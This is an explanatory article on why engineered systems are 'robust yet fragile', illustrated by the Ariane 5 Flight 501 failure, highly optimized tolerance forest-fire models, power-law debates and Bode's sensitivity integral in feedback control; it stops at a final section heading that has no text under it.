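# Robust yet fragile: why complex engineered systems survive expected disturbances and collapse from unforeseen ones

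## What does "robust yet fragile" mean?

Engineers and complexity researchers call a system "robust yet fragile" when it withstands the disturbances its designers expected but fails badly under one they didn't, often a small one. They have applied the phrase to power grids, the Internet, banks, rockets and living cells. The theories behind it come from physics, control engineering and the study of networks, and they do not all describe the same thing. Investigators traced the 1996 loss of a European rocket, for example, to one conversion between number formats, and published the whole chain of events.

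### Ariane 5's first flight

On 4 June 1996 the European Space Agency (ESA) launched its Ariane 5 rocket for the first time, from Kourou in French Guiana. According to ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996), it carried four Cluster satellites for studying how the Sun and the Earth interact. The rocket flew normally for about half a minute, then veered off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presents the findings of the board of inquiry, which had the telemetry and the two guidance units, recovered from the debris.

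Ariane 5 steers by feedback. An inertial reference unit, a box of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer, measures the rocket's orientation and movement, and the main computer uses those measurements to correct the rocket's course by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two such units with the same hardware and software. One supplied the data while the other ran alongside it, and the main computer would switch to the second if the first failed.

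The standby unit shut down 36.7 seconds after the main engine ignited. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, began to break up at about 39 seconds, and destroyed itself, as its designers had intended it to do in that state.

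Both units had stopped while converting a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. On the older Ariane 4, which used nearly the same unit, the number always stayed below that limit. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster, so the number overflowed. The conversion was part of a routine that aligns the unit before launch and has no use after lift-off. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because the Ariane 4 engineers had wanted to be able to restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989.

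The overflow alone need not have ended the mission. The specification required the processor to stop after any software error, and Lions traced that rule to the Ariane programme's habit of designing only for random hardware faults. If one unit breaks at random, it makes sense to stop it and use the spare. But both units ran the same software with the same design error, so the rule shut them both down even though their hardware was working.

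### A definition with four blanks

Whether Ariane's guidance was robust depends on which property and which disturbances one has in mind. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, define a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a given set of perturbations, which are changes in the system's parts, inputs or surroundings that could disturb what it does. Applying this definition requires specifying the system, the property, the set of perturbations, and a measure of invariance, meaning how far the property may shift and still count as unchanged. Fragility is the absence of that invariance, so calling a property fragile requires specifying the same four things.

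For Ariane, we can define the system as the two inertial units and the main computer, and the property as the main computer receiving correct attitude data. The property counts as unchanged if any gap in the data lasts no longer than a switch between units. Even with these three definitions fixed, whether the system is robust depends on the perturbation.

| Perturbation | Does correct attitude data still reach the main computer? |
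|---|---|
| A random hardware fault in one unit | Yes: the main computer switches to the other unit |
| Unrelated hardware faults in both units | No: there is no third unit |
| The trajectory of Ariane 4 | Yes: the velocity-related number stays below the limit |
| The trajectory of Ariane 5 | No: both units stop, about 0.05 seconds apart |

Whether a system is robust also depends on which property we consider. The rocket's guidance was fragile to the perturbation that ended its mission, but its ability to destroy itself if it broke up in flight was robust to the same perturbation. The self-destruct system fired correctly at an altitude of about 4 kilometres.

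The statement "this system is robust" doesn't specify which property is robust, to which perturbations, or by what measure. According to Alderson and Doyle, it can mean only that the designers handled their trade-offs well, so a buyer can't learn from it which faults the system will survive. An engineer can test a statement that specifies all three. *Perspectives on Robustness and Resilience of Complex Networks* describes one such case, a grid of wind power plants. The property is power production, the perturbations are uncertain wind and attacks on the communication nodes between plants, and the measure is how much production the grid loses.

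### Planned for, accepted and unforeseen

Designers plan for some perturbations, knowingly accept the risk of others, and never think of the rest. The design envelope is the set they planned for. For Ariane, it included a hardware fault in one unit but not two unrelated hardware faults in the same flight. Designers who fit two units instead of three accept that risk, usually because more protection would add expense, weight or computing time. Unforeseen perturbations also lie outside the envelope, but nobody chose to exclude them.

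Before or after a failure, a reviewer can find and reopen the decision to accept a risk. An unforeseen risk is not on any hazard list, so a reviewer will not find it by working through the list.

Ariane's overflow was partly foreseen. Lions found that the engineers had gone through the code and identified seven variables whose conversion could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that later overflowed, because they had set a workload ceiling of 80 percent for the unit's computer and reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. But nobody had worked out what values the variable that overflowed could take if the alignment routine kept running after lift-off, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The engineers had accepted the risk that a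 conversion could overflow, but they did not foresee that this one would do so on every normal flight of the new rocket.

*Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (Doyle and Carlson, 2000) distinguishes perturbations that a system was never designed to handle, such as a new virus, from known kinds of disturbance whose odds the designers misjudged. Misjudged odds do the most harm for the hazards that seem least likely, because those receive the fewest resources. Ariane's overflow fits the second category better than the first, but the classification depends on how specifically one describes the event. The list of anticipated hazards included a number overflowing, but not this number overflowing 30 seconds after an Ariane 5 lifts off.

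An unforeseen disturbance can still be foreseeable. The supplier could have fed the unit simulated acceleration signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory on the ground, and Lions concluded that this test would have exposed the failure. Nobody ran it, chiefly because the trajectory was not in the specification. The project had also planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it expected the units to have already passed their own equipment tests.

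### Reliability, redundancy and resilience

Engineers use three neighbouring words that are easy to confuse with robustness, and Ariane 5 separates them well.

Alderson and Doyle define reliability as robustness to one set of perturbations, the failure of components. A system can therefore be highly reliable and still fragile to a change in its surroundings. The Ariane 5 mission failed even though both inertial units were in working order when they shut down and the main computer did exactly what its program required with the data it received.

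Designers add redundancy to make a system robust, duplicating a part so that a spare can take over if it fails. How much this helps depends on whether the copies fail independently. Suppose each unit has one chance in a thousand of failing during a launch. If the failures are independent, both units fail in one launch in a million. If a tenth of the failures come from a cause that strikes both units at once, the pair fails in about one launch in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. If every failure has a shared cause, the second unit adds no protection. Engineers use the term common-mode failure for several parts failing together from one shared cause, without one failure causing the next. Ariane's overflow was a pure case because both units ran identical software, and the spare failed first. Alderson and Doyle call redundancy "a limited and blunt tool", useful against uncertain components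 but not against a changing environment.

Resilience is the ability to regain a function after losing it, although some writers use the word more broadly to include robustness. Ariane 5's guidance system had almost none. An inertial unit cannot simply restart in flight, because its attitude is too difficult to recalculate once the processor has stopped. Lions recommended that no sensor ever stop sending its best estimate, and ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) committed the programme to removing the processor shutdown and switching off the alignment routine after lift-off. Removing the shutdown matters more for the general problem, because it would help against software errors that nobody has found yet.

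Feedback complicates all three. It lets engineers build an accurate machine out of inaccurate parts, because the controller keeps correcting the error. But it also gives the controller power over the whole machine. Ariane's nozzles had to be strong enough to steer the rocket, so they could also push it far enough off course to tear it apart. Alderson and Doyle regard automated control as the main source of the robust-yet-fragile pattern because the mechanism that gives robustness in normal operation can do extreme damage when it fails or when someone hijacks it.

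### Where the phrase comes from, and its four uses

The idea took its modern form in December 1998, when the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed a theory of designed systems. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they argued that optimising a system against expected hazards makes it perform well but also leaves it acutely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated perturbations. By June 2000, the words "robust, yet fragile" had appeared in the abstract of a paper by Doyle and Carlson. Other researchers have since attached the phrase, or the pattern it describes, to different claims. Each claim concerns different perturbations, so evidence for one does not automatically support another.

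Carlson and Doyle argue that complex systems are robust to the disturbances their designers had in mind and fragile to others. The Ariane 5 crash, one of their examples, partly fits this account, because engineers gave up some protection to keep the computer's workload under an 80 percent ceiling. But software reuse explains more of the accident than optimisation does. The routine that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5, and a thorough optimiser would have deleted it. The engineers kept it so that the rocket could share software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

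Their theory also predicts that the sizes of losses follow a power law, a distribution in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size. Under such a law, if a loss of 20 is a quarter as common as a loss of 10, then a loss of 2,000 is also a quarter as common as a loss of 1,000. Under an exponential distribution with the same drop between 10 and 20, a loss of 2,000 would be 4^100, or about 10^60, times rarer than a loss of 1,000. Very large losses are practically impossible under an exponential distribution, but under a power law they are just rare, so planners have to account for them.

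The next use concerns networks, which consist of nodes, such as routers or banks, and the links between them. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, drew two networks with 130 nodes and 215 links each. Each link counts toward the degree of two nodes, so the average degree in both networks is 430/130, or about 3.3. In one network, most nodes have close to the average number of links, and the five best-connected nodes link directly to only 27 percent of the nodes. In the other, most nodes have one or two links and a few hubs have many, so the top five link directly to more than 60 percent. Degrees in networks of this second type follow a power law, which is separate from the power law in sizes of losses.

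If someone removes enough nodes, a network falls into pieces. A connected piece that still holds a sizeable share of all the nodes is the giant component, and any two nodes inside it can reach each other. For a large network with links placed at random, Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, gives its size by the equation

S = 1 − e^(−zS),

where S is the share of nodes in the giant component and z is the average degree. The reasoning is short. A node lies outside the giant component only if none of its neighbours lies inside, and with z neighbours on average the probability of that is e^(−zS). When z is below one, the only solution is S = 0 and there is no giant component. At z = 1.5 it holds about 58 percent of the nodes, and at z = 3 about 94 percent. A modest change in the number of links can therefore decide whether a network hangs together at all.

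Albert and colleagues reported in 2000 that networks with hubs stay connected when nodes fail at random but break apart when an attacker removes the hubs. They did not call this "robust yet fragile". Doyle, Alderson and colleagues did in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (2005), though they disputed that the Internet's core has such hubs. The distinction here is between random failure and targeted attack, and an operator may foresee an attack and still be vulnerable to it.

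Watts was writing about cascades, in which each failure causes further failures. He took the phrase from Carlson and Doyle's 1999 paper *Highly optimized tolerance*, which has the same main title as the first paper, but he gave it a different meaning. In his version, a system absorbs shocks for a long time and then suffers an enormous cascade from a shock that looked no different beforehand. This version doesn't divide shocks into types, so even a designer who had correctly listed every possible shock could not tell from the list which one would bring the system down.

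The idea reached finance after the banking crisis of 2008. In his speech *Rethinking the financial network*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, described a banking network that was robust to small shocks but fragile to large ones. Links between banks spread a small loss thinly enough for each bank to bear its share, but beyond some size of loss the same links pass the damage on. Haldane blamed two developments of the preceding decade, complexity and homogeneity. The network had grown harder to understand, and the institutions in it had grown more alike, so they could fail together for the same reason, as Ariane's two units had.

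## Why does optimising against expected hazards create sensitivity to others?

The most fully worked answer comes from a model of a forest. Carlson and Doyle explained their theory of highly optimized tolerance (HOT) with trees, sparks and firebreaks because a computer can optimise such a forest and anyone can see how it fails. The model is useful because every form of protection in it reduces the timber yield, so one can trace where the fragility comes from. Carlson and Doyle stressed that it has very little to do with real forestry.

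### The forest model

The forest is a square grid, with 32 sites on a side (1,024 in total) in Carlson and Doyle's examples. The designer plants a tree on each site or leaves it bare, and then a single spark lands. The spark has no effect on a bare site, but if it hits a tree, the fire spreads between adjacent trees until the whole connected patch has burned. A closed line of bare sites acts as a firebreak. The designer doesn't know where the spark will land but knows the probability for each site, for instance from records of past fires.

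The yield is the share of all sites that still hold a tree after the fire, averaged over the possible sparks. Each site left empty for a firebreak means one fewer tree, whether or not a fire ever reaches it.

Planting at random gives poor yields, not much more than 59 percent at best. When trees cover less than about 59 percent of the sites, they form many separate patches, and a fire burns only one of them. Above that density, which physicists call the critical point, one patch stretches across the whole grid. A spark will probably hit that patch, so each additional tree increases the expected loss by more than one tree, and the yield falls.

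Carlson and Doyle tried two ways of doing better. In one, they planted the whole grid except for straight horizontal and vertical cuts, and searched for the best number and position of cuts. In the other, they started from bare ground and added one tree at a time, always on the site that raised the expected yield most. With this second method, they chose each site without considering later ones and tested only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts, but still reached yields above 0.9. In these examples, sparks fell mostly near one corner. Under Carlson and Doyle's formula, a spark there was roughly 10^20 times more likely than one in the opposite corner. The finished forests had many small patches near the corner where sparks were common and a few very large ones far from it.

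Such a forest copes well with the sparks it was planted for, but two kinds of change do great damage. The first is a flaw in a firebreak. Suppose a patch of 10 trees where sparks are common borders a patch of 300 where they are rare. One stray tree in the firebreak joins the two patches, so each spark that would have burned 10 trees now burns 311. In a random forest, one extra tree makes almost no difference on average.

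The distribution of sparks can also change. If sparks land evenly over the whole grid, the chance of hitting a patch is proportional to its size. The largest patches, which the designer left large because sparks almost never landed there, now burn most often. Carlson and Doyle found that the frequency of fires then increases with size instead of decreasing. The change does not affect a random forest, because its sites were not arranged for a particular pattern of sparks.

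### How large should each patch be?

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved the forest model with calculus by replacing the grid with a continuous surface of area 1. Let p be the density of sparks at a given point, s the area of the patch around it, a the cost of a firebreak per unit length, and g a constant close to 1 that depends on the shape of the patches.

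A spark burns the patch it lands in, so each unit of area contributes p × s to the expected loss. Firebreaks run along the edge of a patch, and the edge grows only with the square root of the area, so large patches need less firebreak per unit of area. The cost works out at 2ag/√s. The designer wants to make the sum of the two as small as possible:

p·s + 2ag/√s

The first term rises with s and the second falls. The sum reaches its minimum where the derivative with respect to s is zero, which means p = ag/s^(3/2), or

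s = (ag/p)^(2/3).

In d dimensions, the general rule is s = (ag/p)^(d/(d+1)). Patches should be small where sparks are common and large where they are rare, but patch size changes less than proportionally with spark density.

Suppose a busy zone and a quiet zone have equal area, but sparks are 1,000 times rarer in the quiet one. Patches in the quiet zone are then 100 times larger, since 1,000^(2/3) is 100, and it has a tenth as much firebreak. Its expected loss is a tenth of the busy zone's, because its fires are 100 times larger but 1,000 times rarer. The designer accepts the possibility of a huge fire in the quiet zone because it adds so little to the average loss.

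If sparks start reaching the quiet zone at the busy zone's rate, its patches are still 100 times larger than the busy zone's, and the expected loss there is 1,000 times what the designer planned for. A designer with no spark map could have spread the same total length of firebreak evenly, making every patch 3.3 times the size of the busy zone's optimised ones. The table compares the two layouts, with the optimised forest's planned loss in the busy zone set to 1.

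| Layout | Expected loss if sparks fall as planned | Expected loss if the two zones swap spark rates |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patches | 1.1 | 100 |
| Equal patches, same total length of firebreak | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Using the spark map cuts the loss to a third when the map is right and multiplies it by thirty when the map is wrong. The damage occurs because the designer concentrated protection where it would do the most good if the map were right, even though every firebreak in the optimised forest is intact and the calculation contains no mistake.

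The same formula gives the sizes of the fires. A fire of size s or larger can start only where the spark density is ag/s^(3/2) or less. If the sparks follow a bell curve in two dimensions, the probability that one lands at a place with density p or lower is simply p divided by the density at the peak. Therefore

P(fire of size s or larger) = (ag/p_max) · s^(−3/2).

This is a power law. A fire ten times larger is 10^1.5, or about 32, times rarer. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relation is a straight line with a slope of −3/2 in two dimensions and −(1 + 1/d) in d dimensions. The sparks follow a bell curve, which thins out far faster than any power law, so the heavy tail comes from the design. Newman and colleagues showed that many other spark distributions give the same slope with a slight bend, while sparks with power-law tails give different slopes. Their simulations on a 128 by 128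 grid agreed with the calculation. Carlson and Doyle's simulations had given a slope of about −1, which Newman and colleagues tentatively attributed to too few data points.

### Sharing out a fixed budget

In their 2000 paper, Doyle and Carlson dropped the map and kept only the budgeting problem. The designer divides a limited resource among possible events to minimise the expected loss, the sum of all the p_i × l_i. Here p_i is the probability of event i, and l_i is the loss it causes, which shrinks as the event's share of the resource, r_i, grows. *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, by Manning, Carlson and Doyle, restates the model and solves it.

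In the best allocation, one more unit of resource would reduce the expected loss by the same amount wherever the designer put it. Otherwise, moving some resource from one event to another would pay. If losses fall with the d-th power of the resource, this condition leads to

r_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+d)) and l_i ∝ p_i^(−d/(1+d)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the second relation leaves out a small constant. With d = 2, an event 1,000 times rarer gets a tenth of the resource and causes 100 times the loss, just as in the forest.

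Doyle and Carlson built the model as a generalisation of Claude Shannon's theory of data compression, in which common symbols get short codes and rare ones get long codes. The model's resource can be anything limited that reduces losses. The Ariane engineers faced a small version of this problem when they chose which variables to protect.

An event missing from the list gets no resources, so its loss in the model's formula is unlimited and only the size of the system caps the damage. This is probably too pessimistic for most real systems, because in the model, protection against one hazard does nothing against another. A real firebreak stops a fire regardless of what started it, and protection against listed hazards can also give some protection against similar unlisted ones at no extra cost. The model best describes cases where protection is specific, such as a check on one particular variable.

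### A more cautious designer

Newman and colleagues also objected to the goal of maximising the average yield. Even with perfect firebreaks and a correct spark map, a designer who pursues this goal will see disastrous fires fairly often, because fire sizes follow a power law. They compared this designer to a gambler who always bets to maximise the expected return and is certain to go broke eventually.

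They gave the designer an aversion to large losses. If s is the share of the forest that burns, the designer maximises the average of

u(s) = (1 − s)^α/α

instead of the average yield. At α = 1 the two goals coincide. Lower values of α give large losses more weight, and below zero the loss of the whole forest counts as infinitely bad. They named the result COLD, for "constrained optimization with limited deviations". Small fires still follow the old power law, but the probability of a fire falls towards zero as its size approaches that of the whole forest.

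This caution lowers the average yield only slightly. On a 128 by 128 grid, the mean yield was 0.904 for the plain optimiser, 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. By giving up at most 1.6 percent of the forest's area in average yield, the designer eliminates the risk of losing the whole forest. Newman and colleagues warned that the sacrifice could be greater in other models or where firebreaks are expensive.

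COLD weakens one part of Carlson and Doyle's theory. Their power law appears only if the designer is indifferent to risk, and most people who build dams or power stations are not. Newman and colleagues suggested that evolution might come closer to this, since natural selection could improve average output regardless of rare disasters.

They calculated how well COLD limits losses from the expected sparks, but they only conjecture that it also protects against gaps in firebreaks and changes in where sparks land. They reason that the largest patches are smaller, so two patches that merge make a smaller fire, and a spark in an unexpected place has less to burn. This is plausible for sparks that move into quiet zones. But with a fixed amount of firebreak, smaller patches in the quiet zones mean larger ones in the busy zone, so a COLD forest would do worse than a HOT one if the sparks became even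 more concentrated there.

### A forest with many owners

Nobody designs a whole power grid or the whole Internet, so Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, divided a simulated 128 by 128 forest into equal square plots with between 1 and 16,384 owners. Lightning was most likely to strike in one corner. Each owner planted to maximise the number of their own surviving trees, minus the cost of planting. The owners revised their plots in turn, each responding to the others' current layouts, to approximate a state in which no owner could gain by changing alone.

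In the extreme case where each site has its own owner and planting is free, every owner plants a tree, because a bare site earns nothing while a tree has some chance of surviving. This leaves no gaps, so the first lightning strike burns the entire forest.

With fewer than 256 owners, the forest as a whole did much better, and in many of the settings it did almost as well as under a single planner. A single planner would have left the land far from the dangerous corner as one huge patch, but the owners there cut firebreaks to keep out their neighbours' fires, and some neighbours ended up sharing them. With 16 owners, the firebreaks were already spread almost evenly over the forest, with little relation to where lightning struck.

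Dividing the forest among many owners made it less dependent on the lightning map. When Vorobeychik and colleagues moved the centre of the lightning to random places, forests with 16 to 1,024 owners were much less fragile than the forest with a single planner. But under the original lightning, large fires grew larger as the number of owners increased. Carlson and Doyle's theory predicts that heavy tails and sensitivity to surprises occur together, but here the tails grew heavier while the sensitivity fell. A record of large losses is therefore a poor guide to how a system will respond to a change in its hazards.

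### Self-organised criticality

Physicists already had another explanation for power laws when Carlson and Doyle proposed theirs. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced self-organised criticality, the idea that some systems drift to a critical point and stay there without a designer or outside tuning. Marković and Gros (2013) explain it in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* with the original example, a sandpile on a grid.

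Grains fall one at a time on random sites of a grid. When a site holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours. Any neighbour that now holds four grains topples too, and the avalanche continues until every site has fewer than four. Grains leave only over the edge of the grid. After enough grains have fallen, the pile stays near a state where the next grain may move nothing or set off an avalanche across the whole grid, and avalanche sizes roughly follow a power law.

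The forest version is similar. Trees sprout at random on bare sites and lightning occasionally strikes. New trees join patches until a fire clears one, and the forest settles near the density at which it has patches of every size.

A self-organised forest and an optimised one can both have power-law fires, but they have little else in common. The self-organised forest has ragged, fractal patches and a low yield. Its largest fires start from the same kind of sparks as its small ones, and changing where lightning strikes doesn't change its fires, because no part of the forest is adapted to a particular pattern of strikes. The optimised forest has compact patches, clean firebreaks and a high yield, but is very sensitive to where the sparks fall. Only the optimised forest is robust yet fragile in Carlson and Doyle's sense, so it matters which of the two, if either, real systems resemble.

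### What the fire records show

The models predict different slopes for the share of fires that reach a given size. The table gives the predictions for a two-dimensional forest.

| Model | Slope | A fire ten times larger is rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organised forest | −0.15 | 1.4 |
| HOT, fixed budget | −1/2 | 3.2 |
| HOT, continuous forest | −3/2 | 32 |

Newman and colleagues noted that their own slope of −3/2 was far from the value of about −1/2 measured for real forest fires. In *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (2005), Moritz, Morais and colleagues compared fire records with the fixed-budget model instead. They used 4,284 fires on United States Fish and Wildlife Service land, 164 in Alaska, 298 around Canberra, and 120 large fires in the western United States between 1150 and 1960, dated from tree rings. A slope of −1/2 fitted all four sets well,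 while the self-organised model's −0.15 was much too flat. They chose the smallest and largest fire sizes to suit each record, but the slope between those sizes follows from the model if fires spread over a surface and stop at its edges.

In a fifth record, from Los Padres National Forest in California, about 800 fires burned 9,900 square kilometres over 85 years, and the 15 largest accounted for half of that area.

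One version of HOT fits and another misses badly, a difference Manning and colleagues traced to how plentiful the firebreaks are. The continuous model assumes so many that patch size changes smoothly from place to place, whereas with few firebreaks it jumps. To study both cases, they placed a limited number of firebreaks along a line on which sparks become exponentially rarer. They obtained the slope of the continuous model for small patches and that of the fixed-budget model for large ones. Fire records consist mainly of large fires, so they should show the fixed-budget slope.

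This reconciliation needs a further assumption, because in their solution each patch determines the length of the next, and the lengths soon become enormous. Starting from a patch of length 1, in suitable units, the next ones measure 1.7, 4.6, 96 and about 5 × 10^41. One optimised system therefore has far too few large patches to show a slope. Manning and colleagues obtained a clear line only by pooling many systems with slightly different layouts. They suggested that real catalogues are mixtures of this kind, which may well be true, but nobody has shown it for the fire records.

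Moritz and colleagues argued that HOT does not require a designer, and that long exposure to fire could have organised the vegetation in forests such as Alaska's. They then tested the idea with a detailed simulator of the Santa Monica Mountains, which models terrain, weather, regrowth and the speed at which fire spreads, but includes no optimisation. Over 500 simulated years, its fires followed nearly the same curve as the Los Padres record, except that the two largest were smaller because the simulated area was smaller.

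Moritz and colleagues took this as a sign that the simulator had inherited some organisation from the real vegetation. Consistent with this, when they let a flammable foreign grass take over after fires, the curve became flatter and very large fires became too common. But terrain, weather and fuel could also produce the curve without optimisation, which is a simpler explanation, and they acknowledged that their findings do not prove HOT to be the cause. *The Random Domino Automaton on the Bethe Lattice and Power-Law Cluster-Size Distributions*, a more recent mathematical paper, still credits the self-organised forest model with reproducing some properties of real wildfires, while calling it obviously oversimplified.

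Power outages would be a fairer test, since engineers do design grids. Manning and colleagues list outages among the fixed-budget model's successes, but they cite earlier work and present no outage data of their own. A good fit would also not establish the cause, for the same reasons as with fires.

### Why a power law does not identify its cause

It is hard to tell whether data follow a power law. Researchers used to plot their data on logarithmic axes and look for a straight line, but Marković and Gros show that other heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal, also look straight over a limited range. Researchers need many events across several orders of magnitude to tell these distributions apart, and large disasters are too rare for such data to accumulate quickly.

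In 2009, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman re-examined many claimed power laws with stricter statistics. According to Marković and Gros's summary, some of the data turned out to be exponential or log-normal. Other data were consistent with a power law, sometimes with a cutoff at large sizes, but did not rule out the alternatives. Marković and Gros plot four of the best-known examples: Californian earthquakes, solar flares, wildfires on American federal land and the sizes of files on the Internet. None of them follows a power law over its whole range.

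The other difficulty is that even a real power law does not identify the mechanism behind it. Self-organised criticality and HOT both produce power laws, and Marković and Gros describe several other mechanisms that do. The exact slope narrows the choice only somewhat. Variants of HOT alone give slopes of −1/2, −1 and −3/2, and a simulator without any optimisation matches the variant that fits the fire records.

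Carlson and Doyle themselves ranked the power law as the least important of HOT's four features, after high yield, specialised structure and sensitivity to surprises. They proposed disturbing the system as a more direct test. If its behaviour changes radically when someone rearranges a few parts, alters its surroundings or replaces carefully designed elements with random ones, it is probably a HOT system. In their example, water in a straight, smooth pipe can keep flowing in an orderly way at speeds about a hundred times higher than in a rough, twisting one, but at those speeds a little roughness or vibration is enough to make it turbulent. Engineers can run this kind of test on a pipe or a computer network, but hardly on a national grid in operation, which may be why the debate has relied so heavily on curves fitted to old records.

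### When protection is cheap

Carlson and Doyle (2002) went further in *Complexity and robustness*, claiming that specialised structure and robust-yet-fragile behaviour are inevitably linked. Their own forest model gives some reason to doubt this. Manning and colleagues point out that trees fill an area while firebreaks follow lines, so a firebreak one site wide takes up a smaller share of the land as the grid grows.

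Suppose the designer of a 32 by 32 forest has no spark map and leaves two evenly spaced rows and two evenly spaced columns bare. This makes nine patches of 100 trees, so at least 800 of the 1,024 sites, or 78 percent, keep their trees wherever the spark lands. The optimised layouts yielded more than 90 percent on average, so full protection against a wrong map means giving up more than a tenth of the forest. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, ten bare rows and ten bare columns make 121 patches of 8,100 trees, and at least 97.2 percent of the sites keep their trees after any single spark. As the grid grows, the guaranteed yield approaches 100 percent, and knowing where the sparks will fall can add almost nothing to it.

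Manning and colleagues regard this as a defect of the grid model, because real firebreaks are expensive to cut and maintain, and the other versions of HOT include that cost explicitly. But it does show that optimisation makes the forest sensitive to surprises only while protection is so scarce that the designer has to ration it by expected hazard. A forest designer with more money can buy more firebreaks, but in machines controlled by feedback, some of the rationing remains however much the designer spends.

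## Must protection in one place be paid for in another?

One form of this trade-off is a theorem about machines controlled by feedback. Under a few conditions, no controller can avoid a trade-off in how strongly the machine responds to slow and fast disturbances.

### Feedback and Bode's integral

Cruise control uses feedback, as Ariane's steering did. The controller measures the car's speed and adjusts the engine to correct any error. Hills and gusts of wind disturb the speed. Engineers break such disturbances down into waves of different frequencies, measured in radians per second (rad/s). One cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s. A long hill consists mostly of low frequencies, and gusts contain higher ones.

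The sensitivity function S is the ratio, at each frequency, of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without it. Feedback cuts the effect to a tenth where |S| is 0.1, but makes it worse where |S| is above 1, because corrections arrive late. If a gust has already reversed by the time the engine responds, the engine pushes the car the same way as the wind.

The formula is S = 1/(1 + L), where L is the factor by which the controller and the machine together multiply a signal of that frequency. L is a complex number because it includes delay as well as size. S is small when L is large, but if L reaches −1, S becomes infinite and the loop oscillates without any disturbance.

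The American engineer Hendrik Bode found that

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas cancel exactly. Control engineers call this the waterbed effect. It requires a linear loop, with effects proportional to their causes, that is stable both when closed and when someone disconnects the feedback. L must also fall off at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies.

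The last condition matters because the integral is below zero if L falls only as 1/ω, as Frazzoli (2011) shows in *Bode Integral*. For example, a loop with L = 10/(iω) reduces disturbances at every frequency and has an integral of about −16. But the sensors, computers and motors in a real loop all add lags, which make L fall faster.

Suppose an engineer wants to cut disturbances tenfold from 0 to 10 rad/s. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, the reduction has an area of 2.3 × 10 = 23, and an equal area of amplification has to appear at higher frequencies. If that area is spread evenly from 10 to 100 rad/s, its height is 23/90, or about 0.26, and disturbances there grow by a factor of e^0.26, about 1.3. If it is confined to the range from 10 to 20 rad/s, disturbances there grow tenfold.

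Stein (2003), in the printed version of a 1989 lecture to control engineers, explained why an engineer can't make the amplification unnoticeable by spreading the area thinly over an endless range of frequencies. Even a thin layer of amplification requires L to follow a precise curve across the whole range, and above some frequency no one knows a physical machine well enough to ensure that. Structures bend, computers sample too slowly and motors run out of power. Stein called the range below that frequency the available bandwidth. It depends on the hardware, so a cleverer controller can't extend it.

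Strong amplification also leaves the loop close to instability. If |S| is 10 because L is −0.9, a gain 11 percent higher than the engineer assumed brings L to −1. Concentrating the amplification in a narrow band therefore makes the machine sensitive both to disturbances in that band and to errors in the engineer's model.

### Machines that are unstable without control

If the machine is unstable without feedback, the integral is positive. Each unstable mode, which would grow as e^(pt) on its own, adds πp to the integral. If p is 6 per second, the mode would double every 0.12 seconds, and it adds about 19.

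| Where the amplification goes | Stable machine | Unstable machine, p = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 rad/s | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 to 20 rad/s | 10 times | 66 times |

Stein illustrated this with a stick balanced on a hand. For a stick with its mass at the top, p is √(g/length), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so shorter sticks fall away faster. He estimated a person's available bandwidth at roughly 2 cycles per second. Even if the person spread the amplification evenly over that range, it would be 2.2 times for a one-metre stick and 12 times for a ten-centimetre one. Practice can't reduce the peak amplification below these figures.

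The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, had p = 6 in some conditions, like a stick about 30 centimetres long. Its designers had made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds to reduce drag, which made it highly unstable at subsonic speeds. The bending of its fuselage and the sampling rate of its computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 rad/s. Stein calculated from Bode's integral alone that any controller that worked well up to 3 rad/s would amplify some disturbances by a factor of at least about 1.75. That exceeded what the military standard for safety margins allowed. Several design teams failed to find an acceptable controller, and the X-29 flew only because it received an exemption. It completed 374 test flights without an accident.

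The Swedish Gripen fighter was about half as unstable, but one crashed in 1989 and another in 1993. Stein attributed both crashes to oscillations that began when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. The loop is then no longer linear, so Bode's integral doesn't apply directly, but the available bandwidth has in effect shrunk. In simulations of an X-29 controller with such a speed limit, the aircraft followed small commands but went out of control after a slightly larger one, so a pilot can fly such an aircraft for a long time without learning how close the limit is.

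### An optimal controller with almost no margin

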